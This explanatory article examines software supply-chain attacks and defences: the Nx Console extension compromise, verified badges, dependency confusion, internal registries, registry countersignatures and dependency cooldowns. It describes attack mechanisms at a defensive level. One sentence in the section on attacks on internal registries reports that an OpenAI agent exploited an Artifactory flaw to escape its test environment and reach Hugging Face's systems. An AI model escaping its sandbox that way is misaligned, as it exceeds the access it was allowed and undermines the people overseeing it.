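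On the evening of 11 May, an Nx contributor installed the packages for an unrelated project and received a malicious TanStack release that was 77 minutes old. The project had a seven-day cooldown, which should have blocked any release less than seven days old. But the project also required pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without a warning because pnpm has supported cooldowns only since 10.16.

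The malware took the contributor's GitHub token and used it within 74 seconds. The attacker then added a workflow designed to steal the organisation's secrets and deleted the records of other workflow runs. These actions appeared in Nx's audit log, but nobody was monitoring it.

Any core contributor could publish Nx Console without another person's approval. Nx already required that approval for its main tools but had overlooked this repository. The Marketplace accepted the malicious version as an upload from the compromised contributor. Hsu does not say which credential the attacker used to upload it. The last recorded use of the stolen GitHub token was two days before the upload.

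The upload reached the Marketplace at 12:30 UTC and passed Microsoft's automated checks. At 12:36 a maintainer who was not expecting a release received the email that the Marketplace sends after every upload, and withdrew the upload at 12:47. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026) puts the exposure at about 18 minutes. Nx's summary gives about 11 because it counts from the email.

The attacker had also published the extension on Open VSX, a separate registry used by editors derived from VS Code, such as Cursor. Open VSX sends no email after an upload, and the maintainer thought to look there only after dealing with the Marketplace. The malicious version stayed available on Open VSX for about 36 minutes.

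Nobody has established how many people received the malicious version. Microsoft counted 28 installs, and Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 network addresses. Nx's own data showed that the malicious version started about 6,000 times. One user can start an extension repeatedly, so this does not mean 6,000 victims. But if those 69 copies were the only ones, each would have had to start nearly 90 times on average. Nx suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. This seems the most likely explanation, since VS Code can automatically replace an installed extension with a new version.

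The malware started with the extension. It collected passwords and keys for GitHub, npm and cloud services, took the contents of the 1Password password manager if the user had unlocked it for command-line use, and left a backdoor on the machine.

The day after the attack, GitHub disclosed that someone had stolen about 3,800 of its internal repositories after a malicious VS Code extension compromised an employee's device. GitHub did not officially name the extension. Kurmi reports that Nx's chief executive confirmed the company was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the Nx Console release.

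A verified badge would not have helped users detect the attack, because the malicious version came from the extension's real publisher. Nx now requires someone other than the person who starts a release to approve it, which would have stopped an attacker who controlled only one contributor's account. Collina proposed a similar second approver for popular npm packages.

### Automatic updates

Since version 1.97, VS Code has prompted users to confirm that they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions. Someone who already had Nx Console would have received the malicious update without this prompt.

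On 3 June, two weeks after the attack, Microsoft released VS Code 1.123, which waits two hours after a new version of an extension appears before installing it automatically. Users can still update by hand at any time. Administrators have been able to change the delay since version 1.125, according to NT Compatible.

The two-hour delay would have kept the malicious Nx Console from everyone who relied on automatic updates from the Marketplace, because the maintainer withdrew it well within that time, but that speed depended on one person reading a routine email. The malicious axios 1.14.1 stayed on npm for nearly three hours, so a two-hour delay would have ended before it was removed.

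Programmers quoted by InfoQ made a similar complaint. Some wanted a longer delay, and one pointed out that a person still has to confirm what a scanner flags. Others wanted Microsoft to release updates to a small share of users first, or to make extensions request specific permissions, as phone apps do. A colour theme has the same access to a user's files as a debugging tool, a problem that permissions would address but no delay can.

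Extensions from Microsoft, GitHub, OpenAI and some other companies are exempt from the delay. Microsoft calls these companies "trusted publishers", a label unrelated to npm's trusted publishing. InfoQ finds the exemption strange because these companies' accounts are among the most valuable to steal. The exemption is based on the assumption that updates from well-known companies are safer, which the Red Hat attack gives good reason to doubt.

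### A borrowed check mark

OX Security's *Can You Trust That Verified Symbol?* reports that in May and June 2025 the company's researchers found they could make editors show the verified symbol on an extension they had written. VS Code decided whether to display the symbol by asking the Marketplace for the publisher's status, using an identifier it read from the extension's own files. When the researchers copied the relevant values from a verified extension into theirs, VS Code displayed the verified extension's check mark, ratings and download count beside their own.

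Their extension opened the calculator, a harmless way to prove that it could run commands. The same approach worked in Visual Studio, IntelliJ IDEA and Cursor.

Microsoft replied that VS Code was working as designed and that the problem did not need an immediate fix. An attacker could not publish such an extension on the Marketplace, so a user would have to install it from a file obtained elsewhere. Microsoft also said that signature checks, by then on by default, would prevent the changes. OX Security tested again on 29 June and found that the method still worked.

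JetBrains said its editor, IntelliJ IDEA, warns users who install a plugin from a file. Cursor said it did not verify extension signatures.

Microsoft is right that this was not a way into the Marketplace, but installing from a file is an ordinary practice, and Microsoft's publishing guide notes that some projects include these files in their GitHub releases. Users who do this need an accurate symbol more than those who install from the Marketplace, because the file may not have gone through the Marketplace's scans. npm's provenance avoids this mistake because each record includes the package's hash.

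### What "verified" means in other registries

Open VSX uses "verified" for a much weaker check than Microsoft's badge. According to Open VSX's *Namespace Access*, an extension appears as verified if the person who published it belongs to the extension's namespace (the publisher part of its name) and that namespace has at least one owner. Cursor lists extensions from Open VSX but has its own rule for verifying them. According to a reply to Nethanel's *Python Extension verification request* on Cursor's forum, the publisher needs a custom domain with a link back to the Open VSX listing. The same extension could therefore be verified in one catalogue and unverified in the other.

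Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires publishers to control a domain before they can publish under the matching name, so only someone who controls example.com can claim names beginning with com.example. NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET packages, lets owners reserve the beginning of a name and shows a check mark on packages that use it. Docker Hub, which distributes programs packaged with everything they need to run, gives badges to companies that join its Verified Publisher programme.

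These checks help against lookalike names, because a programmer looking for a company's official extension can check that the company's domain appears beside the mark. They do much less against stolen credentials, so a registry needs other defences. NuGet added trusted publishing in September 2025. In August 2026 it limited new publishing keys to 30 days and set all older keys to expire on 1 November (Microsoft, 2026).

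Open VSX has been working on checks for the extensions themselves. The Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes plans to detect impersonation and known malicious patterns, and to hold suspicious uploads for review before anyone can install them.

### How people read the badge

Companies that issue badges evidently expect some users to think the badges guarantee more than they do. In 2021 GitHub replaced the "verified" badge on apps in its marketplace with one for publishers, to show that it had examined "publishers, and not apps" (GitHub, 2021). GitHub's *About marketplace badges* now warns that GitHub does not inspect other companies' code. Microsoft has a separate blue badge for apps that use its business login service, and its *Publisher verification* page cautions that the badge does not indicate quality.

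Microsoft describes the VS Code badge less carefully. In a 2025 post on Marketplace security, it advises programmers to look for the badge as "an indicator of trustworthiness", and in its documentation it calls the badge "an extra signal of trust". Both pages explain what Microsoft has verified, but a programmer who sees only the check mark does not see that explanation.

Even specialists can misread the badge. OX Security wrote that Microsoft's verification confirms "the legitimacy of both the publisher and the extension", although Microsoft scans all extensions and awards the badge to publishers. This single example and the companies' warnings, which show only what the companies expect users to think, are not good evidence of how many programmers treat the badge as a judgement of safety.

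There is slightly better evidence on whether they would be wrong to do so. *Developers Are Victims Too* (2024), a study of the Marketplace, found the badge on 7% of the extensions it had tagged as potentially harmful, so a programmer who installed only verified extensions could still have installed one that the study considered suspicious. Some of the tagged extensions may have been harmless, however. Koi's *A Letter to Microsoft* counted about 1,800 verified publishers among some 45,000, or 4%. The difference between 7% and 4% does not show that verified publishers are more dangerous, because one figure counts extensions and the other counts publishers, and a verified company may well publish more extensions than an individual does.

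## Dependency confusion and how internal registries prevent it

Checking a package's publisher is little use if the installer fetches the package from the wrong registry. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed how easily this can happen. Birsan published packages on public registries under the names of companies' private packages, sometimes with higher version numbers. The companies' build systems downloaded Birsan's packages instead of the private ones and ran the code in them.

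Engineers call this attack dependency confusion. It did not rely on a mistyped package name or a stolen account or token. Birsan reported it to at least 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal, Netflix and Uber, and earned at least $130,000 in rewards, according to CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*.

### Two registries and one name

Suppose a shipping company has written a private Python package called port-fees. The company's own registry holds versions 1.4.0 and 1.4.1, and everything else the company uses comes from PyPI. A programmer installs the package with this command:

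`pip install --extra-index-url https://packages.shipping.example/simple port-fees`

The option makes pip, Python's installer, search the company's registry as well as PyPI. An attacker who has learned the package's name uploads port-fees 99.0.0 to PyPI. pip then takes these steps:

1. It finds 1.4.0 and 1.4.1 on the company's registry and 99.0.0 on PyPI.
2. It puts all three in one list and gives neither registry priority.
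3. It installs the highest version, 99.0.0. As Willison (2021) pointed out at the time, this is how the option normally works.

A version range would not help much. If the company's projects accept only versions below 2.0.0, the attacker can upload 1.99.0 as well.

| Where pip looks | Versions the project accepts | Version installed |
|---|---|---|
| Both registries | Any | 99.0.0, the attacker's |
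| Both registries | Below 2.0.0 | 1.99.0, the attacker's |
| PyPI only, because a setting is missing | Any | 99.0.0, the attacker's |
| The company's registry only | Any | 1.4.1, the company's |

Requiring an exact version works better, but the risk returns whenever someone updates the package, according to AWS's *Tighten your package security with CodeArtifact Package Origin Control toolkit*. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) shows that an extra registry added for one private package can also supply a malicious, higher-numbered copy of a public one.

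The attacker has to know the private package's name, but these names can leak. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, lists lockfiles, build logs and error messages among the places where they leak. Finished apps can also reveal them. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) extracted 671 npm package names from the files of 808 iOS apps. Nobody had registered 79 of these names on npm, and they came from 27 apps with a median of 500,000 installations. Some of the 79 may be false alarms, because a company can reserve the first part of a name without publishing anything under it. An attacker could exploit the others only if the app's developers had also misconfigured their installer.

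### The parts of an internal registry

The safest row in the table is the last, but few companies can do without public packages, and copying each one in by hand is a lot of work. An internal registry instead fetches public packages when the company's machines request them. JFrog's Artifactory, Sonatype's Nexus and Amazon's AWS CodeArtifact are widely used products of this kind. They typically combine four parts:

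- private storage for the packages that the company writes
- a proxy, which fetches public packages on request and keeps copies in a cache
- a single address that serves both private and public packages, so that clients need no other source
- rules on which source may supply which names

When a machine requests axios, the registry checks its cache and, if it has no copy, fetches one from npm and stores it for later requests. When a machine requests port-fees, the registry should look only in private storage.

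The single address does not guarantee this. Some internal registries can merge the public and private version lists for a name, which creates the same flaw as in pip, but on the server, where the programmer cannot see it. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) calls merging "a very bad idea" and recommends products that cannot merge the lists. According to CNCF, certain Artifactory configurations contributed to the confusion in Birsan's demonstration.

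SLSA (2024) describes a common alternative, which is to check the private registry first and the public one only if the name is missing. This stops port-fees 99.0.0, because the search ends when it finds port-fees in the private registry. But if the company later deletes port-fees, an old build server that still requests it will receive the attacker's version. GitHub therefore advises companies never to let requests for a deleted internal name go to the public registry.

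Looking in the private registry first can also break builds even when there is no attacker. Suppose the company has a private package called foo, and the public package bar depends on an unrelated public package that is also called foo. A programmer who installs bar will get the company's foo, and bar will probably fail.

### Rules about names

npm avoids both problems with scopes, which are prefixes such as `@shipping` in `@shipping/port-fees`. A company can connect its scope to its internal registry with one line in a project's `.npmrc` settings file:

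`@shipping:registry=https://packages.shipping.example/`

The npm client then sends every request for an `@shipping` package to that address and the rest to its default registry. Several scopes can share a registry, but each scope points to only one, so the client never compares versions from two sources.

The company should also register the `@shipping` organisation on the public npm registry, even if it never publishes anything there. Registration is free. If someone then starts a new project and forgets the `.npmrc` line, the request for `@shipping/port-fees` goes to public npm, which has no such package, and the build stops. If an attacker had registered the organisation first, they could have published a package under that name, and the build would have installed it.

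*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) identified two scoped packages in a dataset of malicious software, `@ibm-ptc/greet-me` and `@swiggy-private/analytics`, as attempts at dependency confusion against IBM and the food delivery company Swiggy. The names alone do not show whether either company used those scopes.

For .NET packages, NuGet has a more general rule called source mapping, which Microsoft previewed in September 2021. Without it, NuGet searches every configured source, and if two of them have the package, the programmer may not be able to predict which one NuGet will use. Source mapping lets a company list name patterns for each source. In the example from Microsoft's *Introducing Package Source Mapping* (2021), packages whose names begin with `Contoso.` come only from the company's registry, and the pattern `*` sends everything else to nuget.org. If a package matches more than one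 pattern, NuGet uses the most specific. Every package, including indirect dependencies, has to match a pattern.

A company whose internal package names have no common prefix can make its own registry the default source and allow only packages with chosen names, such as those beginning with `Microsoft.`, to come from nuget.org.

CodeArtifact applies its rules on the server, so they do not depend on each project's settings. Every package has two switches, one for publishing versions directly and one for fetching them from outside. By default, the source of the package's first version determines how both are set, according to AWS's *Editing package origin controls*. If the company publishes the package first, CodeArtifact blocks outside versions. In AWS's example, a company has published versions 1.1 and 2.1 of a package when version 3.0 appears on a public registry. CodeArtifact does not fetch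 3.0, so clients never see it. If the package first came from a public registry, CodeArtifact allows outside versions and blocks direct publishing, so a team that wants to publish its own patched copy has to change the switches.

This default does not protect a package until the company first releases it. If a build requests port-fees before then and the attacker has already uploaded a version, the attacker's version arrives first. An administrator can prevent this with a rule that blocks outside sources for every package name with a given prefix. AWS gives the example of a company that does this for all Python packages whose names begin with "mycompany".

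Packages that were in CodeArtifact before about May 2022 have no such protection by default. AWS left both switches on for them to avoid breaking its customers' builds. It offers a toolkit for changing many packages at once, but the automatic mode changes nothing in repositories that connect to a public registry. Blocking outside versions there might break something. Those repositories are the most exposed to dependency confusion, and their administrators have to draw up the list of internal packages themselves.

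### How the rules fail without warning

Programmers may not notice dependency confusion, because the attacker's package installs under the expected name and the build can still finish without visible errors.

| Rule | Where it is set | How it can fail without an error |
|---|---|---|
| npm scope | The project's or user's `.npmrc` | The line is missing, and an attacker owns the scope on public npm |
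| NuGet source mapping | `nuget.config` | An older tool ignores it, or the machine already has a copy of the package |
| CodeArtifact origin controls | The internal registry | The package predates May 2022, or the machine bypasses the registry |

Microsoft's *Package Source Mapping* describes the NuGet failures. When a package is already in the folder that a user's projects share, NuGet uses that copy without checking where it came from, so Microsoft recommends a separate folder for each project. An outdated copy of pnpm caused the same kind of silent failure before the Nx Console attack.

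Settings can also override one another. NuGet combines machine, user and project configuration files, so a project can inherit a source that its own file doesn't list unless that file clears the inherited sources first. McCann points out that a variable on a build server can replace the registry address a project specifies.

An internal registry's rules apply only to requests that reach it. A laptop with npm's default settings downloads packages directly from the public registry, and the internal registry has no record of the downloads. A company can prevent this by blocking direct connections from its network to public registries, so that a misconfigured install fails. GitHub urges companies to treat these failures as alarms and fix them immediately. A programmer in a hurry may be tempted to switch back to the public registry instead, which removes the protection.

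### Countersigned packages

McCann argues that all these defences share the weakness of depending on settings and leaving no evidence in the package itself. Once port-fees is installed, nobody can tell from its files which registry supplied it. McCann proposes adding that evidence and has built a version of this for Mashin, a platform for AI workflows.

Each registry would have its own pair of cryptographic keys. The author signs a package before release. The registry then checks the author's signature, the contents and the author's right to use the name, and adds a countersignature to show which registry accepted the package. The company records the names its registry may supply in each project's settings, along with the fingerprint of the registry's key, a short code that identifies the key. This is pinning, as in the earlier proposals for pnpm, but applied to the registry instead of the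 build workflow.

McCann assumes that the attacker can publish under any unprotected name on a public registry, learn the company's private package names, change an installer's settings and run a fake registry. McCann also assumes that the attacker cannot break into the company's registry, steal signing keys or alter packages in transit.

Suppose the attacker changes a build server's settings so that requests for `@shipping` packages go to a registry the attacker controls. That registry offers version 99.0.0 with its own countersignature. The installer compares the key's fingerprint with the one the company pinned, finds that they differ and rejects the package. McCann expresses the protection as an upper limit on the probability of a successful attack:

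`P(attack) ≤ P(settings compromised) × P(registry's key stolen)`

If the chance of compromised settings were 1 in 100 and the chance of a stolen key 1 in 1,000, the limit would be 1 in 100,000. McCann's threat model rules out stolen keys, so the second probability and the limit are both zero.

However, the formula does not hold for the design as McCann first describes it. The pinned fingerprint is in the same file as the rules about names, so an attacker who can edit that file can replace the fingerprint with their own registry's, without stealing a key. McCann recommends keeping fingerprints in a separate, protected file, and the scheme needs this separation to stop such an attacker. Without it, the scheme still catches accidents, such as a missing address that sends a request to the wrong registry, as long as the fingerprint is still in place.

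The checks took one to two milliseconds for a small package on an Apple laptop-class processor, and the signatures and other records added a few kilobytes. After an incident, an auditor could also use the countersignature to find out where an installed package came from. NuGet comes closest to this today. It has had registry countersignatures since 2019, but McCann notes that they are optional and that NuGet does not enforce them by default during installation.

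The scheme has practical gaps as well. It has no way to revoke a stolen key, so machines would keep accepting packages the thief signed. An attacker who intercepts the connection when a company first fetches the fingerprint can supply a false one. The scheme also doesn't protect against lookalike names or attackers who deceive an author, because the registry countersigns those packages as usual.

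### What a plain proxy passes on

Rules about names do not stop a compromised author either. In the axios attack, the malicious release had the right name and came from the right registry. If the weather site's build server had requested axios through a plain proxy at 01:00 UTC on 31 March, the proxy would have fetched the malicious version, 1.14.1, from npm, stored it and passed it on. GitHub advises companies to trust a proxy exactly as much as the data it fetches.

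After the axios attack, Docker recommended that companies place an internal registry between their build systems and public registries, and that they scan and approve package versions before use. Only the scanning and approval could have kept out axios 1.14.1. As part of this vetting, many companies hold back new releases for a few days.

A plain proxy can prolong an attack. npm removed the malicious axios at 03:15, but that did not delete copies in companies' caches. If a programmer had updated the weather site's lockfile to 1.14.1 during those three hours, a build the next day would have failed without a proxy, because npm no longer had the file. A proxy might have supplied its cached copy, whose hash would have matched the lockfile. Kalu and Davis list copies that get out of sync with the public registry among the risks of proxies and mirrors. After an attack, a company therefore has to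 find and delete the bad versions in its cache.

The cache also keeps builds running when the public registry is unavailable, and if the internal registry logs its downloads, investigators can see which machines received a malicious version.

### Attacks on the internal registry itself

Every machine in a company may install packages from the company's internal registry, so an attacker who controls the registry can reach all of them. McCann's threat model does not cover this attack, but it happened to OpenInfra Europe, part of a foundation that supports open-source cloud software.

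On 28 August 2026, JFrog disclosed a flaw in Artifactory that let a stranger become an administrator without logging in. Attackers began using it three days later and took over OpenInfra Europe's Artifactory server the same day. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that the organisation discovered this only on 15 September, after the server denied access to a legitimate user. OpenInfra Europe told everyone who had downloaded packages from the server since 28 August to stop using them and treat them as potentially compromised. At the end of September it still did not know the full extent of the damage.

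The flaw affected self-hosted servers in their default configuration. Techzine's *Software targeted in Hugging Face attack exploited again* reports that the security company watchTowr saw attackers create administrator tokens for themselves and map users, groups and stored credentials. watchTowr advised companies with vulnerable versions to assume that attackers were already inside. By 11 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added two more to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). In July, an OpenAI agent had used another Artifactory flaw to escape its test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

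Attackers do not always need administrator rights, or even to change a package. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Oligo found in Artifactory's package metadata. One involved the index that clients use to find each package's download address. Artifactory built these addresses partly from text in a user's request, without checking that the text came from a trusted part of the system.

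For Helm, a package system for cloud software, Artifactory then cached the index under a hash of the address. The hash had only about four billion possible values, so an attacker could construct a malicious address with the same hash as a real one, and later users would receive the attacker's index. A scan of the stored packages would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker had not changed them. The other flaw let a logged-in user with suitable access write to protected files, including some that hold npm signing keys. JFrog has fixed both flaws.

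Keeping the registry off the public internet makes a takeover harder, though an attacker who has compromised an employee's laptop may still be able to reach it. Countersignatures would help less against a takeover than they do against dependency confusion. McCann recommends keeping a registry's key in a hardware device that never releases it, but an attacker who controls the server might still be able to make the device sign malicious packages.

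An author's signature gives better protection here because the registry does not hold the author's key. Kalu and Davis argue that packages need such signatures whenever they pass through proxies and mirrors, because the public registry's controls do not cover those systems. An installer could use npm's provenance to detect that someone had altered a public package inside the company's registry, if it checked the provenance record against the expected repository. But npm does not produce provenance for private packages, so port-fees would need a signature from the company.

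## Cooldowns and approval in internal registries

An internal registry that copies whatever npm offers would have passed axios 1.14.1 to every machine that requested it. To keep such a release out, the registry can delay every new release, scan it and hold back anything suspicious, block it until an employee approves it, or build the package from source instead of using the published file.

### What each policy costs

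A waiting period, or cooldown, takes the least work of these measures. An administrator sets a number of days, and the registry leaves younger releases out of the version lists it sends to installers. A project that accepts a range of versions gets the newest one in that range that is old enough. The company relies on outsiders to find any malware, and on npm to remove it, before the wait ends, rather than judging each release itself. The wait also delays every bug fix and security fix.

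Scanning avoids most of that delay, because the registry passes on a release as soon as the automated checks finish and quarantines only those that look suspicious. Linskens argues in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that this is better than waiting, because cooldowns "can buy time" but "cannot create trust". The article is on the website of Sonatype, which sells internal registries and so has a commercial interest in its claim that such a system can tell safe releases from dangerous ones. The malicious Nx Console release passed Microsoft's automated checks. According to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026), scanners such as the company's own GuardDog detect malware only if they have rules for the signs a particular attacker leaves. Scanners also flag harmless releases, and an employee has to examine each one while a build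 waits.

Human approval takes far more work than a cooldown. A reviewer would probably have refused axios 1.14.1 because it had an unfamiliar dependency and lacked provenance. But a JavaScript application can depend on hundreds or thousands of packages. If a company uses 1,000 packages, each with one new release a month, and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each release, the reviews take 250 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. The company can reduce the work by updating less often, but then it runs old code for longer. It can also review only new packages and let later versions through, but that would not have stopped the axios attack.

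To rebuild a package, the company builds the code from the project's public repository on its own machines and serves the result. This keeps out malware added between the source code and the published file, as in the TanStack attack, but not malware committed to the repository, as with keyv. The company could not have rebuilt Axios 1.14.1, because the repository had no matching commit.

A company that rebuilds packages from source has to keep a working build for each one, including those that need compilers, and must isolate the builds because they run other people's code. Of the npm packages that Santos-Grueiro sampled, 14% list no source repository to build from. A rebuilt file will also often have a different hash from npm's copy, in which case it fails the hash check in existing lockfiles and no longer matches npm's provenance.

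Some companies sell this kind of vetting as a service. ActiveState's *Beyond Dependency Cooldowns* argues for a catalogue that admits packages only after they have been checked, and calls cooldowns a refinement of installing first and scanning later. ActiveState has a commercial interest in that conclusion too.

### What waiting would have stopped

The best measurements are of cooldowns. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known exposure was two and a half days. With no exceptions allowed, a one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown, so it may also have been removed within a week.

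A one-day cooldown might have let through five releases, all of them versions of eslint-config-prettier or @rspack/core. pnpm's no-downgrade policy would have refused them, so the two rules together would have stopped every release in the set. This result depends on the study's inference that those five releases lacked provenance.

These were well-documented attacks, mostly on popular packages, where people notice malware quickly. The study's much larger census of malicious npm versions, which measures how soon GitHub published an advisory about each one, gives less favourable results.

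| Time since publication | Documented malicious releases kept out by a cooldown of this length, of 41 | Malicious versions in the census with an advisory by then, of 4,229 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% |

Registries often remove a package before its advisory is published, so cooldowns would have kept out more of the packages in the census than the last column suggests. The first day of a cooldown provides most of the benefit, and each further week adds less.

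The security engineer William Woodruff popularised cooldowns in November 2025 with a review of ten prominent attacks, described in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026). In eight of the ten, attackers had less than a week before somebody stopped them. Woodruff concluded that cooldowns are a free and easy measure that could reduce exposure by 80 to 90%. His review and the replay study cover several of the same attacks, including those on ultralytics and on chalk and debug, so they do not independently confirm each other.

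Cooldowns also work where checks on the publisher fail. AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* lists five attacks between August 2025 and May 2026, all of which lasted less than a day. In one of them, the TanStack attack, the malicious releases had valid provenance and were available for about 30 minutes. A cooldown would still have held them back, because it depends only on a release's age.

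### How soon people install new releases

Many organisations install packages well within the dangerous period. Datadog reported in February 2026 that half of the organisations it examined had used at least one dependency within a day of its release, and the figure was 54% for JavaScript applications. An organisation that did this once counts the same as one that does it daily, so the figures don't measure how often organisations are exposed.

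Few projects had chosen to delay dependency updates by spring 2026. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Between July 2025, when Dependabot first offered cooldowns, and the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) turned the feature on. None had dropped it completely by the end of that period. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, and the axios attack may have prompted some of this adoption.

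Seven days was by far the most common cooldown setting. Of the 92 repositories whose maintainers gave a reason, 83 mentioned security. But in 43 of the 75 cases where security was the only reason, the maintainers were responding to a warning from an automated checking tool. One such tool, Woodruff's zizmor, flags any cooldown shorter than seven days by default. Seven days may be popular as much because of that threshold as because of anyone's estimate of the risk.

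Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's July announcement that Dependabot now waits three days before proposing an ordinary update, unless the project changes the setting. The 9% figure predates this default, which made waiting automatic for most Dependabot users.

### Settings on each machine or a rule at the registry

A company without an internal registry can set a cooldown in the installers themselves. For a seven-day wait, npm takes a number of days:

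`min-release-age=7`

pnpm takes minutes:

`minimumReleaseAge: 10080`

A programmer who carried the 7 over from npm to pnpm would get a delay of seven minutes.

Cooldowns also differ in what happens when no acceptable version is old enough. A strict cooldown makes the install fail, while a loose one installs a younger release anyway. Since version 11, pnpm has had a loose one-day cooldown by default. This makes no difference for the weather site, which accepts any axios from 1.14.0 up to 2.0.0, because 1.14.0 is old enough and pnpm picks it. But if the site depended on exactly 1.14.1, pnpm would install that malicious release. It would also install a lookalike package that an attacker had created that morning, since every version would be new. In current versions of pnpm, a cooldown that the user sets explicitly is strict, so writing the default value into the settings file would block both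 installs.

Lockfiles can also let new releases bypass a cooldown. According to AWS, `npm ci` installs whatever the lockfile lists, regardless of age. If a programmer without a cooldown updates the lockfile to a malicious release, the build server will install that release even if the server has its own cooldown. pnpm rechecks the lockfile against a strict cooldown and stops if a release is too new.

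Old installers may ignore the cooldown setting. AWS notes that pip 25 does so silently, which makes the setting safe to deploy everywhere but leaves some machines unprotected. The malicious TanStack release reached the Nx contributor because the project's version of pnpm was too old to apply its seven-day cooldown. A setting in a project's files also has no effect outside that project. Paterson (2026) points out in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that running `pip install litellm` once in the wrong folder would have been enough to infect a programmer during the attack on that package in March 2026.

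An internal registry closes most of these gaps because it applies one rule to every installer, whatever its version. If the registry hides every young release, programmers can't override the rule with a command-line flag. If no release is old enough, the installer receives an empty list and has nothing to install. To cover lockfiles, the registry must also refuse to serve the file itself, as well as leaving the version off its list. It must use the date the release appeared on npm, because the date the registry first fetched a copy could make an old release look new. These controls don't protect a laptop that downloads directly from npm.

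Some vendors sell registries with a built-in cooldown. According to AWS, StepSecurity recommends a ten-day cooldown to its customers. The measurements above do not by themselves justify a cooldown that long.

OpenAI's experience shows that a client setting can take time to reach every device after a company decides to adopt it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes the malicious download in its Mac signing workflow to a misconfiguration, part of which was a missing `minimumReleaseAge`. OpenAI then began adding the setting across the company. Six weeks later the TanStack attack reached two employees' devices that did not yet have the new protections, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*. A cooldown at a registry that both devices had to use would have covered them at once. Accounts like these tend to come from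 companies that attackers reached, because a company whose registry held back a bad release may never know it had anything to report.

### One attack avoided and one fix delayed

Suppose a company's internal registry has a seven-day cooldown. The attack on nx in August 2025 would have gone as follows, using the clock times in *Dependency cooldowns*, a blog post on the subject:

- **26 August, 22:32 UTC.** The attacker publishes malicious versions of nx.
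- **23:00.** The company's build server requests the newest nx. The registry leaves out the half-hour-old versions and supplies an earlier, clean one.
- **27 August, 02:44.** npm receives a warning and removes the malicious versions within an hour.
- **2 September, 22:32.** The wait would have ended, but there is nothing left to install.

The same rule is less welcome when the new release fixes a security flaw, as with the uuid package in 2026:

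- **29 April.** The maintainers publish a fix as 13.0.1, by hand.
- **30 April.** A company with a one-day cooldown can install it.
- **4 May.** The maintainers publish 13.0.2 through their usual workflow.
- **6 May.** Version 13.0.1 passes the seven-day cooldown.
- **11 May.** Version 13.0.2 passes too. If the company's programmers also use pnpm's no-downgrade policy, which refuses 13.0.1, this is the first fixed version in that line they can install, 12 days after the fix appeared.

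Those days matter because attackers can use a fix to find the flaw. In the comments under Brockmeier's article, one reader argues that language models now make it quick to work out what a change fixes and how to exploit the unpatched version. Others reply that most flaws do not affect most installations, and that attackers need time to try every potential victim. Both points are fair, but they apply to different companies. A company can probably wait a week to update an obscure internal tool, but it may not be able to wait that long if its public website uses the vulnerable code.

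Companies usually exempt security fixes from the cooldown so that they aren't delayed. Dependabot does this automatically, but only after an advisory is published. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which analyses Java projects, explains that Dependabot starts ordinary updates when a version is released and security updates when an advisory is published. A fix released before its advisory therefore waits like any other release. The study also found that many projects adopt security fixes very late even with Dependabot. An extra week makes little difference to them, but it could multiply the time that a company is exposed if it normally installs fixes within a day.

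An overly broad cooldown exemption can let in an attacker. AWS offers a sample script for npm that finds packages with known flaws and installs the latest version of each with no cooldown. If an attacker had just taken over one of those packages, the script would fetch the malicious release at once. AWS's script for Python is safer because it requires a specific version that an advisory lists as fixed. An attacker could also describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. One of Brockmeier's readers notes that anyone can request a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw, and another replies that doing so would draw attention to the release. An internal registry allows a more careful exception: an employee checks the advisory and the changes, then admits that one version for the whole company.

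### If everyone waited

Paterson objects to cooldowns on moral grounds, arguing that they work because others install the release first, get hacked and raise the alarm, so anyone who waits is free-riding on their misfortune. If everybody waited, nobody would raise the alarm, and the malware would still be there when the cooldown ended.

According to Brockmeier, Woodruff replies that people who wait rely on security companies, which have a financial reason to find malware before anyone installs it. Woodruff also expects that some people will always install new releases immediately. The attacks described earlier mostly support him. Automated scanners flagged plain-crypto-js before axios 1.14.1 existed, and a maintainer discovered the malicious Nx Console release from a routine email.

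Victims did contribute to the response, however. Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic caught the malicious axios releases with a monitoring tool. When he alerted colleagues, they were already handling alarms from an Elastic machine that had installed one. They knew the machine was infected, but learned how only from the tool's findings. An email to npm's security address bounced. In this case, Elastic learned more about the attack from scanning the release than from the infection, and the scan would not have been slower if everyone else had waited longer to install the release.

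The objection is stronger for malware that scanners miss. Datadog expects patient attackers to delay the harmful part of their code until after common waiting periods, and notes that code that doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover. Someone has to run the software and notice something odd, and this happens later if everyone installs later.

Paterson would prefer the public registry to delay new releases itself. In an upload queue, a new release would sit at npm or PyPI for several days before anyone could install it normally, while scanners examined it, volunteers tested it and the project's maintainers received a notice. This would protect even people who have never heard of cooldowns. It would also make stolen credentials less useful, because the real maintainers, who get no notice from a private cooldown, would have days to object to a release they had not made.

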